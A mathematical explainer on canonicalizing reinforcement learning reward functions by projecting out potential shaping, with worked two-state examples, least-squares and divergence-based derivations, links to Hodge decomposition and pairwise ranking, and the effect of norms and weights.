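# Choosing a canonical reward function by projecting out potential shaping

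## Reward functions as vectors and potential shaping as a subspace

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function specifies the task by assigning a number to every step the agent can take. Different reward functions can specify the same task, meaning that they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. Potential shaping, a well-studied source of this redundancy, changes each step's reward by adding a term computed by applying a function to the agent's situation before and after the step. Canonicalization is a rule that picks one reward function from each set of equivalent ones.

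A rule for choosing a canonical reward has practical uses. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the example of measuring the distance between two reward functions. Equivalent rewards should have a distance of zero, and an easy way to ensure this is to replace each reward with its canonical representative before measuring. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting where an adversary searches a set of candidate rewards for the one on which the agent does worst. Noise in the adversary's estimates can move the search back and forth among equivalent rewards without making progress.

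### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it arrives in a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a; these probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. The triple (s, a, s′) is a transition, and the reward function R attaches a number R(s, a, s′) to it. A policy π is a rule of behaviour: for each state, a probability for each action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones, because a reward that arrives t steps from the start enters the total multiplied by γᵗ. The expected return of a policy is the average of that total over everything that might happen:

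J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

An environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. Staying keeps the agent where it is, moving takes it to the other state, and nothing is random. The discount factor is 1/2. Reward A gives 1 for each step of staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise. Starting in state 1, an agent that always stays gets a total discounted reward of 0. An agent that moves once and then stays gets 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always moves gets 0.

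This environment has four transitions. If they are ordered as 1 stay, 1 move, 2 stay, 2 move, reward A is the list (0, 0, 1, 0), and any other reward function on the environment is also a list of four numbers. Adding two such lists entry by entry, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another reward function, so the reward functions form a vector space. Its dimension is four here, and n for an environment with n transitions. Some authors count every triple (s, a, s′) as a transition, whether or not the dynamics allow it. Jenner and colleagues list only the transitions that may be possible, and the two-state environment follows their convention.

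The expected return J is linear in the reward: doubling every reward doubles J, and the return under a sum of two rewards is the sum of the returns. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write J(π) as the sum, over all transitions, of the reward multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on the policy and the environment. Each coefficient is the average discounted number of times that the policy makes that transition, and together they form the policy's occupancy measure. From state 1, always staying has occupancy measure (2, 0, 0, 0), since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Moving once and then staying has (0, 1, 1, 0), and always moving has (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3). Multiplying each measure entry by entry with reward A and summing the products recovers the policies' returns of 0, 1 and 0.

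### Shaping shifts every return by the same constant

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to guide an agent that would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn, but a careless bonus changes the task. Suppose a designer adds 4 to the reward for moving out of state 1, so that reward A becomes (0, 4, 1, 0). Moving once and then staying now earns 5, but always moving earns 4 × 4/3 = 16/3, so the best policy is to move back and forth between the two states for ever. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for driving towards a goal, but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

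Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot do this damage. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent pays the potential of the state it leaves and collects the discounted potential of the state it enters. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping terms of the first three steps are

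[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so after three steps only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀), where sₜ is the state reached at step T. The potential is bounded because there are finitely many states, so for γ below 1 the first term goes to zero as T grows, and the shaping terms over an infinite trajectory add up to −Φ(s₀).

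That total does not depend on what the agent did, so shaping shifts the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by −Φ(s₀). If the start state is random, the shift is the average of −Φ(s₀) over the start states. The argument does not use the dynamics, so it holds in any environment with the same states and discount factor, although tasks whose episodes end also need a condition on the potential at the states where they end. For example, if state 1 has potential 2 and state 2 has potential 0, the shaping term is (−1, −2, 0, 1), and reward A becomes (−1, −2, 1, 1). The three returns from state 1 change from 0, 1 and 0 to −2, −1 and −2.

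Individual steps can still carry a positive bonus; in this example, moving from 2 back to 1 gains 1. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop yields no shaping reward at all. The telescoping sum shows the weaker but sufficient result that no policy can raise its return relative to another's by looping. The guarantee also doesn't require a sensible potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore can derive its potentials from a vision-language model's guidance and preserve the ordering of policies even if those potentials are inaccurate.

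### No other additive term is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If adding a term F to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every base reward R and under all dynamics, then F must be a potential-shaping term.

The phrase "for every base reward" is necessary. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent lands in state 1 and 0.5 if it lands in state 2, and the second swaps these amounts. Under any dynamics, the expected reward for taking that action in that state is positive, so both rewards rank policies by how often, after discounting, they take it. Yet the difference between the two rewards is not a shaping term. It preserves the ranking of policies only when added to that particular base. Added to a reward that is zero everywhere, it creates a preference between policies where there was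 none.

Jenner and colleagues prove the converse under a weaker condition by constructing the potential from F. When the base reward is zero, every policy is optimal. A safe F must keep every policy optimal, so all policies must earn the same return under F alone. It follows that F cannot depend on the action, only on the states at either end of the transition. For any two infinite trajectories that begin in the same state, there are dynamics under which the agent can follow either with certainty. The discounted sums of F along them must be equal, or one policy would beat another. The sum therefore depends only on the starting state s, and we can define Φ(s) as minus that sum. Splitting off the first step of a trajectory gives −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

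Choosing the dynamics is the delicate step in the proof. Ng and colleagues assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other, which allows many choices. A designer usually knows more, for instance that an agent in a grid world moves one square at a time. With fewer dynamics to test F against, more terms could have been safe. Jenner and colleagues show that no additional terms are safe, provided the possible transitions have "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever the agent might go from s to either of two different next states, there are two different actions, one that can lead to each. This lets the proof repair a trajectory that takes the same action twice in one state and reaches two different next states, which is impossible in a deterministic environment. The two-state environment meets the condition because staying and moving lead to different states.

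### The shaping subspace

Shaping is a linear operation on the potential, so a matrix can carry it out. Call it G. It has one row per transition and one column per state, and the column for a state is the shaping term that results from giving that state the potential 1 and every other state 0. For the two-state environment:

| Transition | Reward A | Column of G for state 1 | Column of G for state 2 |
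|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stay | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 1 move | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 2 stay | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 2 move | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

The row of G for a transition from s to a different state s′ has −1 in the column for s, γ in the column for s′ and zeros elsewhere. The row for a transition from s to itself has γ − 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere. Written as a vector, the shaping term of a potential Φ is GΦ. With two states, this is Φ(1) times the column for state 1 plus Φ(2) times the column for state 2.

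A subspace is a set of vectors that contains zero, the sum of any two of its members, and every constant multiple of a member. The vectors of the form GΦ form a subspace, called the shaping subspace. It contains every constant reward. For example, a potential of −2 in both states gives the shaping term (1, 1, 1, 1), so adding one unit of reward to every step is a case of potential shaping.

The equivalence class of a reward R is the set of all R + GΦ. Geometrically, it is the shaping subspace translated to pass through R. The classes are parallel and together fill the space of rewards. We add two classes by adding a member of each and taking the class that contains the sum, and we scale a class in the same way. The result doesn't depend on which members we choose, so the classes form a vector space, called the quotient space.

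Its dimension is the number of transitions minus the dimension of the shaping subspace, which for γ below 1 has exactly one dimension per state. Suppose some potential has no effect, so that Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) for every transition, and let s be the state where Φ is largest in absolute value. If s has any outgoing transition, including one back to itself, then |Φ(s)| = γ|Φ(s′)| ≤ γ|Φ(s)|. Since γ is below 1, Φ(s) must be 0, and so Φ is zero everywhere. Different potentials therefore produce different shaping terms, and the columns of G are linearly independent. At γ = 1 the columns are dependent because a constant potential has no effect. The two columns in the example would become (0, −1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each the negative of the other.

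The example has four transitions and two states, so removing shaping leaves 4 − 2 = 2 dimensions, and two numbers identify each equivalence class. A reward is a vector (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄). From state 1, moving once and then staying earns r₂ + r₃, while always staying earns 2r₁, so the gain from leaving state 1 is r₂ + r₃ − 2r₁. The gain from leaving state 2 is r₄ + r₁ − 2r₃. Shaping changes neither gain, because each is a difference between two returns from the same starting state. The gains are linearly independent, so two rewards are equivalent exactly when both gains match. Reward A and its shaped version (−1, −2, 1, 1) both have gains of 1 and −2.

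*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the same count from policies. For rewards that depend only on state and action, its appendix on computing projections places all policies in a flat region of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. It identifies the directions perpendicular to this region with the shaping terms. With two states and two actions, the number of dimensions is again two.

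Rewards in different classes may still rank policies the same way. Doubling reward A keeps the ranking but changes the pair of gains to 2 and −4. When outcomes are random, Skalse and Abate also point to next-state redistribution, which changes how reward is spread over the possible next states while keeping its expected value for each state and action. Redistribution can't change the reward in the deterministic example, because every action has only one outcome.

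### One subspace, many complements

Liu and colleagues give an example in which two actions lead from one state to another, with rewards r₁ and r₂. Shaping adds the same number to both rewards, so each equivalence class is a diagonal line in the plane of possible rewards, and only the difference Δ = r₁ − r₂ affects the ranking of policies. (The classes have one dimension, rather than two minus two, or zero, because the second state has no way out.) One can choose a representative from each line by setting r₂ to zero, which gives (Δ, 0), or by centring the rewards around zero, which gives (Δ/2, −Δ/2). In both cases, the representatives lie on a straight line that crosses each diagonal once.

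A line of this kind is a complement of the shaping subspace. In any number of dimensions, a complement is a second subspace such that every reward can be written in exactly one way as a member of it plus a shaping term. The map that keeps the member of the complement and discards the shaping term is linear. Applying it again changes nothing because no shaping term remains, so it is a projection. Choosing a complement is equivalent to choosing a projection that removes exactly the shaping terms.

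In the two-state environment, one complement consists of the rewards that are zero on both stay transitions. Its projection sends (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) to (0, r₂ + r₃ − 2r₁, 0, r₄ + r₁ − 2r₃), which puts the two gains on the move transitions. Reward A becomes (0, 1, 0, −2). Another complement consists of the rewards that are zero on both move transitions, and reward A is already its own representative there. Requiring zeros on any two of the four transitions gives a complement, so there are six of this kind. There are infinitely many others, because adding any shaping term to each of two vectors that span one complement gives two vectors that span another. Every choice preserves the ranking of policies, but the representatives can describe the task quite differently. For reward A, (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the agent 1 for staying in state 2, while (0, 1, 0, −2) gives it 1 for entering state 2 and −2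 for leaving.

The subspace alone provides no grounds for preferring one complement. An inner product does. Give each transition t a positive weight w(t), and define the inner product of two rewards R and Q as

⟨R, Q⟩ = Σ w(t) R(t) Q(t),

with the sum running over all transitions. Two rewards are perpendicular when their inner product is zero, and √⟨R, R⟩ is the length of R. The weights must be positive because a zero weight would give length zero to a reward that is not zero. Jenner and colleagues take as their complement the rewards perpendicular to every shaping term, each of which is also the shortest reward in its class. With all weights equal to 1, reward A has inner product −1/2 with the column of G for state 2, and (0, 1, 0, −2) has inner product −2 with the column for state 1. Neither is perpendicular to shaping, so orthogonal projection with equal weights must give a third representative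 of the same class.

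## The smallest equivalent reward: orthogonal projection

Among all the rewards equivalent to reward A, (−1/5, −1/10, 7/10, −2/5) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.7, compared with 1 for A and 5 for (0, 1, 0, −2). Choosing the shortest reward in each class is a natural rule because shaping can make a reward arbitrarily long without changing which policies are better. If length means the square root of a weighted sum of squares, the rule is also a linear projection. Jenner and colleagues derive it by adding discounting to the gradient, divergence and Laplacian from vector calculus.

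### Gradient and divergence

On an ordinary graph, the gradient of a function Φ assigns to each edge the difference between the function's values at the two ends, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Jenner and colleagues insert the discount factor:

(grad Φ)(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the shaping term of Φ, so G is the matrix of grad. The discounted return of a gradient depends only on where a trajectory starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. Similarly, the energy needed to carry an object between two places against a force such as gravity doesn't depend on the route.

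The divergence of a flow measures how much more flows out of a point than into it. It isn't obvious where the discount factor belongs here, so Jenner and colleagues define the divergence through its relation to the gradient. In vector calculus, integration by parts links the two: the inner product of grad f with a vector field v is minus the inner product of f with div v. Copying this relation requires an inner product for potentials as well as for rewards. They give each state a positive weight ν(s) and set ⟨Φ, Ψ⟩ = Σ ν(s)Φ(s)Ψ(s). The divergence is the one linear map from rewards to potentials that satisfies

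⟨R, grad Φ⟩ = −⟨div R, Φ⟩

for every reward R and every potential Φ. In the language of linear algebra, it is the negative adjoint of the gradient.

An explicit formula follows from a simple choice of potential. Let Φ be 1 in state s and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is then −ν(s)(div R)(s). On the left, grad Φ is −1 on transitions out of s, γ on transitions into s, and γ − 1 on transitions from s to itself, which count as both. Therefore

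(div R)(s) = [ Σ_out w(t)R(t) − γ Σ_in w(t)R(t) ] / ν(s),

where the sums run over the transitions out of s and into s. The divergence is the outgoing weighted reward minus the discounted incoming weighted reward. With all weights equal to 1, reward A has divergence 0 in state 1 and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in state 2.

The divergence also shows how to shorten a reward. Adding the shaping term of a small potential ε in state s lowers the reward of every transition out of s by ε and raises the reward of every transition into s by γε. To first order, the squared length changes by −2εν(s)(div R)(s), so a small ε with the same sign as the divergence at s shortens the reward. No shaping term can shorten the shortest reward in a class, so its divergence must be zero in every state.

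### Every reward splits in exactly one way

The central theorem states that every reward R is the sum of a divergence-free reward and a shaping term,

R = C(R) + grad Φ, with div C(R) = 0,

that the two parts are perpendicular, and that no other split of this kind exists.

The divergence-free rewards are exactly the rewards perpendicular to the shaping subspace. By the definition of the divergence, a reward D is perpendicular to every shaping term exactly when ⟨div D, Φ⟩ = 0 for every potential Φ. Choosing Φ = div D shows that this requires div D = 0.

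To show that the split exists, let Q₁, …, Qₖ be an orthonormal basis of the shaping subspace, and let Q = Σ ⟨R, Qᵢ⟩Qᵢ. Then Q is a shaping term, and R − Q has inner product ⟨R, Qᵢ⟩ − ⟨R, Qᵢ⟩ = 0 with each Qᵢ. So R − Q is divergence-free, and R = (R − Q) + Q is the split.

To prove uniqueness, suppose R = D + Q = D′ + Q′, where D and D′ are divergence-free and Q and Q′ are shaping terms. Then D − D′ = Q′ − Q is both divergence-free and a shaping term, so it is perpendicular to itself and has length zero. Since all weights are positive, it must be zero.

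Each equivalence class therefore contains exactly one divergence-free reward. It is also the shortest member of the class, because every other member is C(R) + grad Ψ for some Ψ, and the cross term in its squared length vanishes:

‖C(R) + grad Ψ‖² = ‖C(R)‖² + ‖grad Ψ‖².

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for a larger subspace that contains next-state redistribution as well as shaping. For any weighted squared norm, exactly one canonicalization picks the reward with the smallest norm in every class. The proof also splits the space into a subspace and its orthogonal complement, and it does not depend on which transformations the subspace contains.

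The existence step relies on the space having finitely many dimensions. With infinitely many states, a sequence of shaping terms can approach a limit that isn't itself a shaping term, so a class might have no shortest member. Jenner and colleagues give sufficient conditions that rule this out for γ below 1. The main one is that, for every region of the state space, the transitions that start and end within it have a total weight of at least a fixed fraction of the region's weight. This is a continuous version of requiring every state to have a transition to itself. They expect weaker conditions would also work.

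### The formula from least squares

The same projection comes from fitting a potential by least squares. Let W be the diagonal matrix with the weights w(t) on its diagonal, so that ⟨R, Q⟩ = RᵀWQ. The aim is to find the potential whose shaping term comes closest to R, by minimizing

(R − GΦ)ᵀW(R − GΦ).

This is a convex quadratic function of Φ, so it reaches its minimum where its derivative, −2GᵀW(R − GΦ), is zero. That gives one linear equation per state:

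GᵀWG Φ = GᵀWR.

If the matrix GᵀWG has an inverse, then Φ = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀWR. Subtracting GΦ from R leaves CR, where

C = I − G(GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW.

Direct multiplication confirms that C has the required properties. It gives CG = 0, so C sends every shaping term to zero, and GᵀWC = 0, so every output is perpendicular to every shaping term. Applying C twice is the same as applying it once, because C only subtracts a shaping term, and C sends shaping terms to zero.

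The operators of Jenner and colleagues give the same answer in different notation. Their Laplacian, Δ, is the divergence of the gradient. Taking the divergence of both sides of R = C(R) + grad Φ gives div R = ΔΦ, so Φ = Δ⁻¹ div R. If N is the diagonal matrix of state weights, then div R = −N⁻¹GᵀWR and Δ = −N⁻¹GᵀWG. The factors of −N⁻¹ cancel, so the fitted potential and the representative depend on the transition weights but not on the state weights.

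GᵀWG has an inverse exactly when the potential is unique, meaning that only the zero potential has a zero shaping term. This follows because ΦᵀGᵀWGΦ is the squared length of GΦ. The previous section showed that this condition holds for γ below 1 if every state has an outgoing transition. Jenner and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that every state lies on a loop.

The potential Φ is not unique at γ = 1, where adding a constant to it has no effect, and a dead end can also make it non-unique when γ is below 1. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two actions lead from one state to another that has no way out. A potential of γ in the first state and 1 in the second then gives a shaping term of γ × 1 − γ = 0. The shaping term GΦ and the representative are still unique, because the uniqueness proof doesn't use Φ. To choose a single potential, one can fix the free value at zero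 or replace the inverse with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which gives the possible potential with the smallest norm.

Solving for the projection takes little computation in a small environment. Each transition involves at most two states, so building GᵀWG takes time proportional to the number of transitions. Solving the system by elimination takes about |S|³ operations, and fewer when each state connects to only a few others, because most entries of the matrix are then zero. The number of actions affects only the building step. There is no need to construct C, which has a row and a column for every transition. A discount factor close to 1 makes the system more sensitive to numerical error. For example, a constant reward of 1 is the shaping term of the constant potential −1/(1 − γ), so removing this reward at γ = 0.99 takes a potential of −100 in every state.

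### The example with equal weights

In the two-state environment with all weights equal to 1, GᵀG has rows (3/2, −1) and (−1, 3/2), and GᵀR for reward A is (0, −1/2). The equations for the potential are

(3/2)Φ(1) − Φ(2) = 0

−Φ(1) + (3/2)Φ(2) = −1/2.

The top equation gives Φ(2) = (3/2)Φ(1). Substituting this into the other gives (5/4)Φ(1) = −1/2, so Φ(1) = −2/5 and Φ(2) = −3/5. The projection removes the shaping term of this potential:

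| Transition | Reward A | Shaping term removed | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stay | 0 | 1/5 | −1/5 |
| 1 move | 0 | 1/10 | −1/10 |
| 2 stay | 1 | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| 2 move | 0 | 2/5 | −2/5 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The sums of squares add up, 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, as they must when the parts are perpendicular. The representative's inner products with the two columns of G are both zero:

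- State 1: (−1/2)(−1/5) + (−1)(−1/10) + (1/2)(−2/5) = 1/10 + 1/10 − 1/5 = 0.
- State 2: (1/2)(−1/10) + (−1/2)(7/10) + (−1)(−2/5) = −1/20 − 7/20 + 8/20 = 0.

The gains from leaving states 1 and 2 are still 1 and −2. Since two rewards are equivalent exactly when both gains match, the gains must determine the representative. Calling them d₁ and d₂, the representative of any reward in this environment is

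(1/10) × (−4d₁ − d₂, 3d₁ + 2d₂, −d₁ − 4d₂, 2d₁ + 3d₂).

These four entries sum to zero for every d₁ and d₂. The same is true in any environment with γ below 1, because constant rewards are shaping terms, so a reward perpendicular to all shaping terms must have a weighted sum of zero.

### The case for the shortest representative

The projection only subtracts a shaping term, so its output is always in the same class as its input. It also uses the reward only on the transitions in the list, and the designer can leave out any transitions known to be impossible. Jenner and colleagues point out that earlier canonicalizations lack one or both of these properties. The mean-centering in the EPIC distance evaluates the reward even on impossible transitions. DARD, a later method that takes the dynamics into account, still uses some unrealistic transitions and can also move a reward out of its class.

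Another advantage is stability. Because C is linear and never lengthens a reward,

‖C(R) − C(R′)‖ = ‖C(R − R′)‖ ≤ ‖R − R′‖,

so an error in a reward never grows when it passes through the projection. Other complements don't offer this protection. Suppose a measurement overstates the reward for staying in state 2 by 1. The projection that puts both gains on the move transitions turns this error into (0, 1, 0, −2), which has length √5, or about 2.24. Orthogonal projection reduces the length of the error to √0.7, or about 0.84.

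The norm ‖C(R − R′)‖ is the smallest norm of any reward in the class of R − R′, and the members of that class are exactly the differences between a reward equivalent to R and a reward equivalent to R′. The distance between the two representatives is therefore the smallest distance between any members of the two classes, so no other rule for choosing representatives can place them closer together. Skalse and colleagues add that canonicalizations of minimal norm lead to tighter bounds on regret, the return lost by optimizing one reward when another is the true objective.

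The representative depends on the choice of the squared norm and its weights. The agent's behaviour determines the equivalence class, but it doesn't imply that the squared norm is the right measure of length. The representative can also be harder to read than the reward it replaces. For example, reward A is nonzero on a single transition, while its representative is nonzero on all four.

### Fitting a potential from samples

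Most environments of practical interest have too many states for the linear system. But if the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of squares is an average over transitions t drawn with probability w(t):

E[ (R(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s))² ].

One can therefore represent Φ by a neural network and train it by stochastic gradient descent on sampled transitions to reduce this average. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, fitted potentials this way, but with cost functions other than the squared norm. Their method only needs to evaluate the reward on transitions, so the reward need not be differentiable or come from any particular learning algorithm.

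Liu and colleagues refit a potential network throughout training. Before each policy update, they collect a batch of transitions from the current policy, take several gradient steps on the potential, and subtract its shaping term from the rewards in the batch. They bound the error from using N samples in place of the exact projection, and the bound shrinks roughly as N to the power −1/4, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many samples. Their convergence proof assumes that the fitting problem is strongly convex, an assumption they acknowledge doesn't directly apply to a neural network.

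A poorly fitted potential can't change the task, but the resulting reward may not be canonical. Suppose the potential had to be constant across states. Fitting it to reward A would subtract the average reward and leave (−1/4, −1/4, 3/4, −1/4). The shaped version from the previous section, (−1, −2, 1, 1), would become (−3/4, −7/4, 5/4, 5/4). Both results rank policies correctly, but two equivalent rewards have different representatives. A fitted potential can be tested simply by shaping the reward at random, fitting again, and measuring how much the result changes.

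### Helmholtz, Hodge and the ranking problem

The theorem is a discounted version of a classical result. The Helmholtz decomposition states, roughly, that any vector field in three-dimensional space is the sum of a divergence-free field and a gradient. The Hodge decomposition extends this to higher dimensions and to graphs. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) derives the graph version from the fundamental theorem of linear algebra, which says that a matrix's outputs and the vectors its transpose sends to zero form perpendicular subspaces that together span the space. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) uses weighted inner products to show that the ordinary graph divergence is the negative adjoint of the gradient. Jenner and colleagues define divergence by this relation.

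With discounting, the graph Laplacian usually has an inverse. The ordinary Laplacian never does, because a constant function has zero gradient. Flows on graphs are also antisymmetric, so the flow from i to j is minus the flow from j to i. Rewards don't have to be antisymmetric, and a transition from a state to itself can have any reward.

For this reason, Jenner and colleagues can't define the curl, the tendency of a flow to circulate, by summing around triangles, the usual way on graphs. Instead, they compare the returns of two two-step trajectories with the same start and end. In the two-state environment, an agent can get from state 1 to state 2 in two steps by staying then moving, or by moving then staying. The first return minus the second is (r₁ + r₂/2) − (r₂ + r₃/2), which is −1/2 times the gain from leaving state 1. Shaping terms have zero curl, so the curl measures only the part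 of the reward that affects behaviour.

Statisticians use the same decomposition to rank items from pairwise comparisons. Suppose voters say by how much they prefer item i to item j, for many pairs. If the answers are consistent, each one equals the difference between two items' scores, so together they form a gradient on the graph of comparisons. Real answers may contain cycles, with X ahead of Y, Y ahead of Z and Z ahead of X. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) projects the answers onto the gradients by least squares and ranks the items by the resulting potential. The remainder indicates how inconsistent the answers were, and it splits into local cycles and a harmonic part.

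Ranking therefore keeps the potential, which holds the items' scores, and discards the remainder. Canonicalizing a reward does the reverse, because everything that separates one policy from another is in the remainder.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows what ranking can lose this way. It concerns the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to learn a reward from human choices between pairs of AI outputs. The model assumes that the log-odds of choosing one output over another equal the difference between their scores. When all the log-odds are small, the fitted scores are approximately (BᵀWB)⁺BᵀWℓ, where ℓ lists the observed log-odds, B is the undiscounted gradient matrix up to sign, W contains the comparison frequencies, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Apart from discounting and the pseudoinverse, this is the formula for the potential that reward canonicalization removes.

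In Xing's example, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and people favour the better item in every pair, with log-odds of ε for X over Y, ε for X over Z and 5ε for Y over Z. The sum around the cycle is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly. Least squares with equal weights gives X a score of 8ε/3, Y a score of 10ε/3 and Z a score of 0, which places Y above X even though a majority prefers X to Y. The discarded part is a flow of 5ε/3 around the cycle. On real data the discarded part is often small. In 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, Xing found that cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared length of the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would have produced an average of 2.5%.

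### Norms that are not quadratic

The least-squares potential is a linear function of the reward because the derivative of a square is linear. Other measures of length lack this property. For any norm on a finite environment, each class still has at least one shortest member, but it may have several, and even if every class has only one, these shortest members may not form a subspace.

The L1 norm, or sum of absolute values, favours rewards with many zeros. In the two-state environment with equal weights, reward A is the unique shortest member of its class by this measure, with a norm of 1 compared with 1.4 for the least-squares representative. In other classes, several rewards can tie. For example, the reward (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives 1 for every stay, and the equivalent reward (0, −1, 0, −1), which gives −1 for every move, both have an L1 norm of 2. The quantity r₁ − r₂ + r₃ − r₄ is minus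 the sum of the two gains, so it equals 2 throughout the class, and no member can have a smaller L1 norm. Every reward on the line segment between them also has a norm of 2. Least squares selects the midpoint, (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2).

Jenner and Gleave chose the L1 norm and a variant, the average of log(1 + |R|), because both favor rewards with many zeros, which people find easier to inspect. They tested the approach in a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, or at random. In each case, minimization recovered something close to the original. The method worked less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons. These remained noisy, which Jenner and Gleave took as evidence that the learned rewards contained real errors and not just shaping.

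Linearity fails when length is measured by the maximum absolute value, or L∞ norm. Suppose no entry of a reward equivalent to A exceeds m in absolute value. The gain from leaving state 2 is r₄ + r₁ − 2r₃ = −2, and this expression can't be below −4m, so m is at least 1/2. If m = 1/2, then r₁ = r₄ = −1/2 and r₃ = 1/2, and the other gain gives r₂ = −1/2. The unique shortest equivalent of A is therefore (−1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2). By symmetry, the shortest equivalent of (1, 0, 0, 0) is (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, −1/2). These two representatives sum to (0, −1, 0, −1), which has a maximum absolute value of 1. But the original rewards sum to (1, 0, 1, 0), which has an equivalent with a maximum absolute value of only 1/2. Choosing the shortest member is therefore still a canonicalization here, but it isn't linear and so isn't a projection.

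Skalse and colleagues require canonicalizations to be linear, so they warn that a minimal one may not exist for every norm. Skalse and Abate state that minimal canonicalizations aren't unique for the L∞ norm. Their reward functions include rewards for impossible transitions, and next-state redistribution lets those rewards vary freely up to the maximum. The uniqueness in the example above depends on leaving such transitions out.

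Liu and colleagues choose the member of each class that minimizes the same discrepancy they use to define their set of candidate rewards. One of their discrepancies is the expected discounted sum, along a trajectory, of log Σₐ exp R(sₜ, a, sₜ₊₁). They report that a unique minimizer exists, but this measure alone doesn't determine one. Shaping adds the same amount, γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), to the reward of every action inside the sum. That amount can be moved outside the logarithm, and the discounted amounts telescope along the trajectory, so shaping changes the total only by the average of −Φ(s₀). If the potential at the start is free, the measure has no minimum. If it is fixed at zero, as Liu and colleagues assume, every member of the class has the same total, and uniqueness requires some further condition. A weighted sum of squares avoids both problems, because it strictly increases with any departure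 from the divergence-free reward.

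## How the weights determine the representative

A weighted sum of squares singles out one reward in each class, but a different set of weights can single out a different one. Suppose that staying in state 2 counts three times as much as any other transition in the two-state environment. The equations for the potential of reward A become

(3/2)Φ(1) − Φ(2) = 0

−Φ(1) + 2Φ(2) = −3/2.

Their solution is Φ(1) = −3/4 and Φ(2) = −9/8. Subtracting the shaping term of this potential gives a new representative:

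| Transition | Reward A | Representative, equal weights | Representative, "2 stay" tripled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stay | 0 | −1/5 | −3/8 | −7/40 |
| 1 move | 0 | −1/10 | −3/16 | −7/80 |
| 2 stay | 1 | 7/10 | 7/16 | −21/80 |
| 2 move | 0 | −2/5 | −3/4 | −7/20 |

The change is a shaping term with potential 7/20 in state 1 and 21/40 in state 2. The representative therefore stays in the same class after reweighting, and the gains from leaving states 1 and 2 are still 1 and −2. The new representative has a larger unweighted sum of squares than the old one (0.93 against 0.70) but a smaller weighted sum of squares (1.31 against 1.68).

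### Heavier transitions keep less of their reward

The entry for staying in state 2 fell from 7/10 to 7/16 because the fitted potential absorbed more of that transition's reward. The same thing happens in any environment. Let g be the row of G for a transition t, written as a column, and let e be the representative's entry on t. Raising the weight of t by δ changes the equations for the potential to

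(GᵀWG + δggᵀ)Φ′ = GᵀWR + δgR(t).

Subtracting the old equations leaves GᵀWG(Φ′ − Φ) = δe′g, where e′ is the new entry on t. Write h for the number gᵀ(GᵀWG)⁻¹g. The entry then falls by δhe′, which gives

e′ = e / (1 + δh).

For γ below 1, h is positive, so the entry shrinks towards zero as the weight grows and never changes sign. For staying in state 2, h is 3/10 under equal weights, so the entry shrinks from 0.7 to 0.7/(1 + 2 × 0.3) = 7/16. If the entry is zero, then Φ′ = Φ, and changing the weight has no effect on any transition.

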